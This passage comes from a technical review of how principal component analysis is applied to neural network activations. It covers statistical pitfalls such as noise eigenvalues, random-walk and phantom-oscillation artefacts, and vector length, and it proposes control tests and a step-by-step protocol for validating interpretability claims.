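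The 73.1 percent figure needs more caution because the PCA data included the meaningless sequences, which probably increased the variance along this axis. They didn't create the axis, since PCA on each group separately also gave a PC1 that followed perplexity, but PC1's share of the variance could be quite different for ordinary proteins alone. Averaging over a protein also favours broad properties like this one, much as averaging over passages favoured position in GPT-2, so information about a single binding site is unlikely to appear in the leading PCs.

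PC1 also leaves out information that the activations contain. A linear classifier trained on the full activations of the largest ESMC model detected 96.7 percent of human viral proteins while wrongly flagging 1 percent of cellular ones. Perplexity alone detected 39.2 percent at the same false positive rate.

Bigot and colleagues' evidence for the nativeness axis is a strong correlation that recurs in several models, but they did not intervene on PC1. In their early results, further training on viral sequences lowered perplexity and moved those sequences towards the cellular end of the axis. This fits their interpretation, but the training changes the whole model, so the result can't show that PC1 influences the predictions.

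### What helps PCA and what hinders it

The number of things a network has to track seems to affect PCA results more than its architecture does. Li and colleagues found simple loops in Mamba agents that play a single game, while Bhattacharya found that Mamba language models use different parts of their state for different texts. Sentiment classifiers need only one running total, and a few PCs account for most of the variation in their activity. A protein model has to represent many properties at once, and its first PC reflects how well it handles a sequence overall. The leading PCs of language models on general text also tend to reflect broad properties, such as position.

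Reusing a state at every step makes PCA more useful. Information the network retains contributes extra variance, and researchers can check a PCA plot against a single update rule. Mamba has the first advantage but only part of the second, because its update changes with every token. An analysis of its behavior without input may therefore reveal little about its behavior when processing input.

Researchers can't interpret a maze agent's hidden states or a protein model's averaged activations by reading examples, as they can with text. They have to compare PCs with quantities they can compute, such as the agent's route or a protein's perplexity. This helps them avoid seeing patterns in random directions, as annotators did with BERT, but a PC that tracks a quantity nobody has thought to compute would look like noise.

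The quantities compared with principal components also differ in how independent they are of the network. Speech researchers know who is speaking, and a maze has an exact map, just as the correct beliefs are known for transformers trained on hidden Markov models. Perplexity, however, comes from the protein model itself, so its agreement with PC1 relates two properties of the same network and is not direct evidence about biology.

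Measured protein structures could provide an independent check on what a PC represents. An experimenter could move a model's activations along the PC, let the model generate or complete a sequence, and test whether a property such as how much of the protein's surface is exposed to water changes as expected. *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models* (2025) describes a similar intervention using sparse autoencoders instead of PCA. It changed surface accessibility as expected and left the predicted structure intact. Another model predicted that structure, so a laboratory measurement would be a stricter test.

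## Tests that would establish reliability

Investigators could check a protein model against laboratory measurements, but they have no equivalent for a language model, so they have to test its PCs in other ways. One way is to compare a result with what PCA would return if the structure in question were absent. This comparison is needed because PCA returns an ordered list of directions from any data, including random numbers, and some kinds of meaningless data produce very convincing plots.

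### Noise and sample size

Suppose the activations are pure noise, with the same variance σ² in every direction, so that no direction deserves to come first. With n independent samples in d dimensions, the largest eigenvalue that PCA reports is still about

σ² (1 + √(d/n))²

If n samples are pure noise, with independent values of variance σ² in each of d dimensions, the largest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix is about σ²(1 + √(d/n))² when n and d are both large. This is the upper edge of the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which describes the eigenvalues of such noise. With 1,000 samples in 4,096 dimensions, it is about 9.1σ². The variance along PC1 therefore appears to be about nine times its true value, because PCA picks the direction in which these particular samples happened to spread out most.

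Sampling noise also tilts the PCs that reflect real structure. Suppose one direction has variance θσ² on top of the noise. PC1 contains information about that direction only if θ is larger than √(d/n), and even then it is off from it by an angle that depends on the sample size. The last column below gives this angle for θ = 10.

| Samples in 4,096 dimensions | Top eigenvalue from noise alone | Angle between PC1 and the real direction |
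|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.1σ² | 34° |
| 10,000 | 2.7σ² | 12° |
| 100,000 | 1.4σ² | 4° |
| 1,000,000 | 1.1σ² | 1° |

Noise of this kind can't explain a PC that accounts for a fifth of the variance. In the first row, the top noise component accounts for only 9.1/4,096, or 0.2 percent, of the total. Noise is a much bigger problem for the later PCs, where a real feature and a noise direction can have similar eigenvalues.

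The formula assumes independent samples, but tokens from the same passage are not independent. A thousand tokens from ten passages may be equivalent to far fewer than a thousand independent samples.

### What PCA makes of a random walk

Noise is more misleading when it accumulates. A random walk accumulates independent random steps, so it has no destination. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) worked out what PCA does with the positions along a single walk.

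They assume many more dimensions than steps. Independent steps are then almost perpendicular, so the dot product of two positions depends only on how many steps the positions share. The table of these dot products is therefore nearly the same for every walk, and its eigenvectors are cosine waves. After t of n steps, the walk's coordinate on the k-th PC is proportional to

cos(πkt/n)

and that PC explains a share of the variance equal to

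6/(π²k²)

In a high-dimensional random walk, PC1 explains about 61 percent of the variance, PC2 15 percent and PC3 7 percent. The walk appears directed along PC1, moving from one end to the other, while along PC2 it goes out and comes back. Plotting PC1 against PC2 gives a smooth arch, and other pairs of components give more elaborate Lissajous curves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the results matched these predictions very closely.

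If a force pulls a random walk back towards the centre so strongly that each position is independent of the last, the eigenvalues become about equal and no PC dominates. Adding the same small push to every step eventually makes PC1 point in the direction of the push, while the later PCs behave like those of an ordinary walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found variances resembling this second case in the weights of a ResNet-50 as it trained.

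The LessWrong post *the purposeful drunkard* connects random walks to PCA plots of a network's activations across layers. People had interpreted such plots as showing two behaviours, one that develops with depth and another that peaks in the middle layers and then fades. A random walk produces both patterns.

### Smooth data and phantom oscillations

The same waves also appear in data that aren't random walks. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), Shinn showed that PCA returns oscillating components from signals that merely change smoothly over time or space, or that have the same shape but start at different times. In a commentary on that paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording compare the effect to a filter that keeps only slow changes. Very different smooth signals can therefore have similar PCs.

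An appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives a minimal example. Every neuron i produces the same bump z(t), but with its own strength aᵢ and a small delay or advance τᵢ. Its response is then approximately

aᵢ z(t) + aᵢτᵢ z′(t)

where z′ is the rate of change of z. PCA finds a second component shaped like z′, which rises and then dips, although the neurons carry only one signal. The same could happen in a language model if several units respond to one event, such as the end of a sentence, at slightly different tokens.

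*Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) connects principal components to Fourier waves in systems whose statistics are the same at every point of a grid. The waves follow from this symmetry, so finding them reveals little about the forces in a particular system.

This affects how to interpret the winding curves that PCA produced for token positions in GPT-2 and character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In both cases, neighbouring values had similar average activations, and PCA should produce a helix-like curve from any such data. The similarity between neighbours is a real property of the models, but the turns of the curve are not a separate finding.

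Some of these curves are informative. One commenter on *the purposeful drunkard* reports that when a process develops in stages, the turning point of PC2 tends to fall at the midpoint of that development, even if this is far from the midpoint in time. The commenter had only partly proved this and advised readers to treat it with caution.

### FlowLens and the path through the layers

The residual stream is a running sum of the layers' updates, so it has the same form as a random walk, with layers in place of time steps. If 32 layers added vectors of equal length in unrelated directions, the first three PCs would explain about 83 percent of the variance along the path, and plotting them would show a smooth curve with the layers in order.

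In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use their tool, FlowLens, to fit three principal components to the activations at each prompt's last token, pooled across all layers and prompts. On questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark, the activations of each chat model they tested formed smooth curves ordered by layer depth. They believe they are the first to reveal this "layer-aligned geometric trajectory" and treat it as a stable basis for comparing models.

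They did not compare the curves with a random walk, and pooling the prompts doesn't remove the need for that comparison. Part of what each layer adds is the same for every prompt, and these shared parts can form a single random walk that all the prompts follow. If the updates were instead independent across prompts, the prompts' paths would lead in different directions and no single curve would dominate.

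For a suitable comparison, an investigator would measure the average update at each layer and replace it with a random vector of the same length, keeping the scatter of the prompts around the average. They would then add up the random updates, run PCA, and repeat the process a thousand times. Keeping the lengths matters because the updates differ greatly in length, and a random walk with growing steps traces a differently shaped curve from one with equal steps. Liu and colleagues report that the average length of the residual stream rises from 9.26 at layer 0 to 941.86 at layer 31.

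If the real curve fell within the range of the simulated ones, the fact that layers add to a shared stream would be enough to explain its smoothness and order. The individual updates could still be meaningful, since each layer might write useful information in its own direction. If PC1 held much more variance than in the simulations, successive layers would probably be pushing in a common direction.

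This comparison wouldn't settle Liu and colleagues' main claim, which concerns false refusals. A false refusal occurs when a model declines a harmless request such as "How can I smash my exam next week?". They trained models on increasing proportions of safety examples, from none to all. False refusals rose from 63 to 97 percent, while the cosine between each model's third PC and that of the model trained without safety data fell from 1 to 0.75. The change in training data could have caused both trends without either causing the other.

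The paper also describes its remedy as an extra training term that penalises the concentration of variance in a few PCs, but the printed formula is minus the share of variance in the top PCs. Minimising this term during training would increase the concentration. If the formula is right, the improvement in refusals is evidence against the paper's explanation.

### Shuffled data and surrogates

Parallel analysis is the standard way to check whether a component has more variance than chance would give it. SOCR, a collection of statistics teaching materials, lists it among the methods for choosing how many components to keep.

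1. Shuffle each coordinate separately across the inputs. Every coordinate keeps its own variance, but the correlations between coordinates disappear.
2. Run PCA on the shuffled data and record the eigenvalues.
3. Repeat many times. The k-th PC passes if its eigenvalue exceeds, say, 95 percent of the k-th eigenvalues from the shuffled data.

*Theory and evidence of amplitude control by frequency detuning*, a study of coupled neural oscillators, describes a permutation test with 10,000 repetitions. The p-value was the proportion of repetitions in which the simulated share of variance exceeded the real one.

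Parallel analysis rejects a PC that merely follows an outlier coordinate. If a single coordinate holds 41 percent of the variance, it still holds 41 percent after shuffling, so the PC fails the test. But a random walk passes, because shuffling removes the correlation between its successive positions and leaves nearly equal eigenvalues. Ordered data, such as layers or token positions, need a null model that keeps the order.

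The same problem arises when an investigator correlates a PC with a label, because two unrelated quantities that both change slowly often appear to be correlated. In economics, Gonzalo and Pitarakis (2020), in *Spurious Relationships in High Dimensional Systems with Strong or Mild Persistence*, consider this a serious danger when data have both long memory and many dimensions. *Neurophysiological signatures of cortical micro-architecture*, a study of brain maps, tested correlations with PC1 against null models that keep nearby regions similar. The equivalent for text is to shift the labels along the passage by a random number of tokens, wrapping any that run off the end back to the beginning. A PC passes if its correlation with the true labels is stronger than its correlation with nearly all the shifted ones.

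A different kind of surrogate is more useful for testing claims about the shape of the data. In 2017, Elsayed and Cunningham proposed that neuroscientists compare recordings with random data that keep simple statistics, such as the covariances across neurons, times and experimental conditions. For one layer of a network, the surrogate would be Gaussian activations with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. Comparing the two can test whether the real activations form clusters or a ring, because a Gaussian cloud has neither. It can't test explained variance, because the surrogate has exactly the same PCs and eigenvalues as the real activations.

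Dyer and Kording present three datasets that have identical PCs but different shapes: an ordinary cloud of points, several overlapping clouds, and the outline of a dinosaur.

### Untrained networks

Shuffling tests whether activations have structure, but not whether that structure came from training. Even a network with random weights has activations that reflect which tokens are common and which positions are early, and its layers add to a shared residual stream.

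The best evidence that this matters comes from sparse autoencoders. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, a later version of the work on randomly initialised transformers mentioned earlier, trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised copies:

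- In one copy they redrew all the weights from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix.
- In another they did the same but kept the trained vectors for the tokens.
- They also used the Pythia models as they stood before any training.
- As a final control, they gave the trained model a fresh random vector each time a token occurred, so that its input carried no consistent information.

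A language model described what activated each direction, then used the description to judge whether the right tokens had been marked in new examples. In the larger models, the scores for trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the control with inconsistent tokens scored near chance. In the smallest models, the trained networks had a clearer advantage.

A simpler measure did distinguish trained models from randomised ones. Heap and colleagues computed how widely each direction's activity spread across different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if later directions represent more abstract properties. In randomised models, it tended to stay low because most directions responded to only one or a few tokens.

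PCs need the same control, since a readable component such as "punctuation" could easily appear in an untrained network. The investigator can run the trained and untrained networks on the same text, then use regression to predict each trained PC's coordinates from the untrained network's leading PCs. If the prediction is nearly perfect, training didn't create that component. A PC has a nonzero value on almost every token, so the spread over tokens has to be replaced with a comparable measure, the share of variance along the PC that is explained by the current token's identity.

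The result depends on how the random weights are chosen. Weights often grow during training, so a model's starting weights may balance the layers differently from its trained weights. Drawing new random weights at the trained scale avoids this.

A component that appears in both the trained and untrained networks may still be useful to the trained one, because the test limits only what the investigator can attribute to learning.

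### Vector length and outlier coordinates

Like the first tokens and outlier coordinates described earlier, vector length can dominate PC1, even when an investigator samples only one token from each prompt. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) recorded the activations of Gemma 3 4B at the last token of 85 prompts about contradictions, paradoxes and ordinary situations. At layer 12, PC1 explained 92.2 percent of the variance and had a correlation of 0.99995 with vector length.

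When Lee rescaled every vector to length 1 and repeated the analysis, PC1's share fell to 26.1 percent. Someone who saw only the share before rescaling might have concluded that the model represents all these statements along one line. A probe could classify statements as coherent or not from the layer 18 activations with 79 percent balanced accuracy, but the PCA plots didn't separate the categories.

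The test is to refit PCA without the first token, without the outlier coordinates and with vectors rescaled to equal length, then check whether the component is still there. A model could use vector length to represent something, so a component that disappears after rescaling may still be meaningful. It should be labeled "length" until someone shows what the length represents.

### Stable subspaces

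A component should also reappear when the investigator fits PCA to new data. Comparing PCs one by one is too strict, since PCs with similar eigenvalues can rotate into one another. Principal angles compare whole subspaces instead. Let the columns of U be the first k PCs from one half of the data and those of V the first k from the other half. The singular values of

UᵀV

are the cosines of the principal angles. If all of them are 1, the subspaces are identical, even if no PC in one matches a PC in the other.

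Suppose PC1 and PC2 both turn by 45 degrees within their plane. Each has a cosine of only 0.71 with its earlier version, but both principal angles between the old and new planes are zero. The investigator can then trust the plane but should avoid naming the axes.

Chance agreement is very low in a wide layer. Two random 10-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space have an average squared cosine of 10/4,096, or about 0.002. Even weak agreement would exceed this, so passing should require most cosines to be close to 1, for example above 0.95 (an angle below about 18 degrees). The two halves should come from different documents, because tokens from the same document would inflate the agreement.

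In FlowLens, the PC3 of the model trained only on safety data had a cosine of 0.84 with the shared PC3, an angle of 33 degrees. The whole three-dimensional subspace may have moved, or PC3 may only have mixed with PC2 within the same subspace. These possibilities would need different explanations. The cosine of a single PC can't distinguish them, but comparing the full subspaces could.

Principal angles don't work for comparing models trained from different random starts, because one residual stream may be a rotated version of the other. The investigator should instead run both models on the same texts and compare the tokens' coordinates, for example with canonical correlation analysis.

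Stability can't rule out every artefact. For example, the first principal component (PC1) of a random walk has almost the same shape each time. Liu and colleagues removed the question mark from 450 prompts and found that the prompts' projections onto PC1 before and after the change had a correlation above 0.98. A component that mostly reflected depth would pass that test too. They also used a different version of the method, which joins all of a prompt's layers into one long vector, so the result doesn't directly support the curves.

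### Choosing the component in advance

Comparing 50 principal components with 20 properties requires 1,000 comparisons. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about 50 will look significant even if none of the properties is related to any component. Reporting the best match's p-value as though it had been the only comparison would be badly misleading.

A more reliable test chooses the component on one set of documents and checks it on another. Before looking at the second set, the investigator writes down the component, the property, and which end of the component should have more of that property. If several components or layers are still being tested, the significance threshold has to be stricter. Lee corrected for multiple tests with the probe, but not with PCA. Out of 2,000 arrangements of the labels, including the real one, only the real one reached the peak accuracy. This gave a p-value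 of 0.0005, which became 0.0175 when multiplied by the 35 depths tested.

The second set should include texts of another kind, because components in the nested-bracket transformers worked on familiar inputs but failed on new ones. The investigator keeps the PCs fixed, because refitting them would hide such a failure, and chooses new texts to which the label ought to apply. For example, a "formality" component fitted to letters and news should also rank emails and speeches by formality, but it need not rank computer code. If the claim is about function, a model reduced to the chosen PCs should agree with the original model almost as often on the new texts as on the old ones, with the allowed difference set beforehand.

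### Interventions against equal variance

As in the AlexNet experiments, removing a PC may do damage because of how much variance it removes. The control should therefore be to remove a direction with the same variance as the PC. A random direction in a wide layer rarely meets this condition.

It is possible to construct one for any PC except the first and the last. Take a random unit vector a from the span of the earlier PCs and another, b, from the span of the later ones, with variances A and B. For a PC with variance λ, the combination

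w = a cos θ + b sin θ, where cos²θ = (λ − B)/(A − B)

also has variance λ. If PC1 has variance 10, PC2 has 4 and all the others have 1, then cos²θ for PC2 is 3/9. The control takes a third of its squared length from PC1 and the rest from a random mixture of later PCs.

PC1 has no variance-matched control, because by definition no other direction has as much variance, unless there is a tie. One imperfect substitute is to remove a group of later PCs whose variances add up to that of PC1. This matches the total variance removed but spreads the change over many directions. Another is to move each activation as far as removing PC1 would, but along a random direction. This matches the size of each change but can produce activations unlike any the model normally has. If removing PC1 has a large effect, and a larger one than either substitute, that is reasonable evidence that the direction itself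 matters.

A PC passes if it affects the chosen behaviour more than, say, 95 percent of 200 controls do, and changes unrelated behaviour no more than the controls do. For patching, the investigator also has to rule out the patching illusion described earlier.

### A protocol for one layer

The tests that take less work should come first, partly because they determine whether later tests should study a single component or a subspace spanned by several. If only the plane spanned by PC4 and PC5 is stable, there is no point in intervening on PC4 alone.

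1. State the claim, and say whether it concerns coverage, function or readability. Choose the texts, the tokens and the layer.
2. Divide the documents into one set for fitting, one for exploring and one for the final test. Set aside another kind of text as well.
3. Fit PCA with and without the first token, the outlier coordinates and differences in length. Record which components depend on them.
4. Run parallel analysis. If the data have an order, compare them with a random walk or another surrogate that keeps their smoothness.
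5. Refit on separate halves of the documents and compute the principal angles. Treat PCs that rotate into one another as a group.
6. Repeat the analysis on a network with redrawn weights.
7. Use the exploration set to propose a label, write down what it predicts, and have people or a language model test it on the final set and the other kind of text.
8. Intervene on the component, with controls of equal variance, on both kinds of text.

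The tests needed depend on the claim. Steps 1 to 6 are enough to say that a few stable components explain most of the variance and that training produced them. Calling a component readable also requires step 7. Claiming that the model uses a component requires the intervention but not the label.

A component can fail one step and still be worth reporting. If PC1 tracks vector length, the investigator can remove the length and start again with the next component. The report should include the failure, because a reader who sees only the last attempt can't tell how many came before it.

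### Further steps for a circuit

A claim about a circuit needs each component to pass the tests for its own layer, and then evidence about the connections.

1. For each component, measure how strongly the next part of the circuit responds to it, using the gain as well as the variance. This catches directions such as PC3 in the earlier two-layer example.
2. Patch the component along one connection only, using the single-connection test described earlier. The receiving component should change as the proposed circuit predicts.
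3. Keep only the circuit's components in all layers at once, with everything else set to its average, and check that the behaviour survives. Then do the reverse and check that it disappears.
4. Compare the circuit with random ones that have the same number of directions and the same variance in each layer.
5. Repeat the third step on new kinds of input.

Testing all the layers together matters because small losses add up. If reducing any one of five layers to its chosen PCs preserves 95 percent of the model's predictions, and the errors are independent, reducing all five preserves only about 77 percent. The errors could also be correlated, or one layer could correct another's errors, so the separate results don't determine the combined one.

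The random circuits in the fourth step serve as the control at this stage. An untrained network is less useful because it can't perform the task, so it has no behaviour for a circuit to explain.

### What published studies have tested

The studies below each ran at least one of these tests, or a simpler version of it.

| Study | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dey and colleagues, AlexNet | removing PCs, compared with removing equally many neurons | top PCs mattered more in most layers |
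| Maheswaranathan and colleagues, sentiment classifiers | untrained network | variance spread over many more dimensions |
| Friedman and colleagues, bracket transformers | new kinds of input with only a few components kept | often failed |
| Lieberum and colleagues, Chinchilla | patching, then new answer labels | passed on the usual letters, partly failed on random ones |
| Lu and colleagues, Assistant Axis | PC1 compared across models, steering | similar PC1 in each model, steering worked |
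| Liu and colleagues, FlowLens | prompts with and without a question mark | PC1 projections correlated above 0.98 |
| Lee, Gemma 3 | vectors rescaled to equal length | PC1 fell from 92.2 to 26.1 percent of the variance |

The AlexNet comparison does not meet step 8 because it didn't match variance. The strongest results on function come from Chinchilla. FlowLens and the Gemma study have no untrained control and no direct intervention on a principal component while the model runs.

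Several of these tests would take little work. Parallel analysis, principal angles and the random-walk comparison need only the activations researchers have already collected, and a control with an untrained network needs one more pass over the same texts. Interventions with matched variance take longer because each of the 200 controls requires running the model again.
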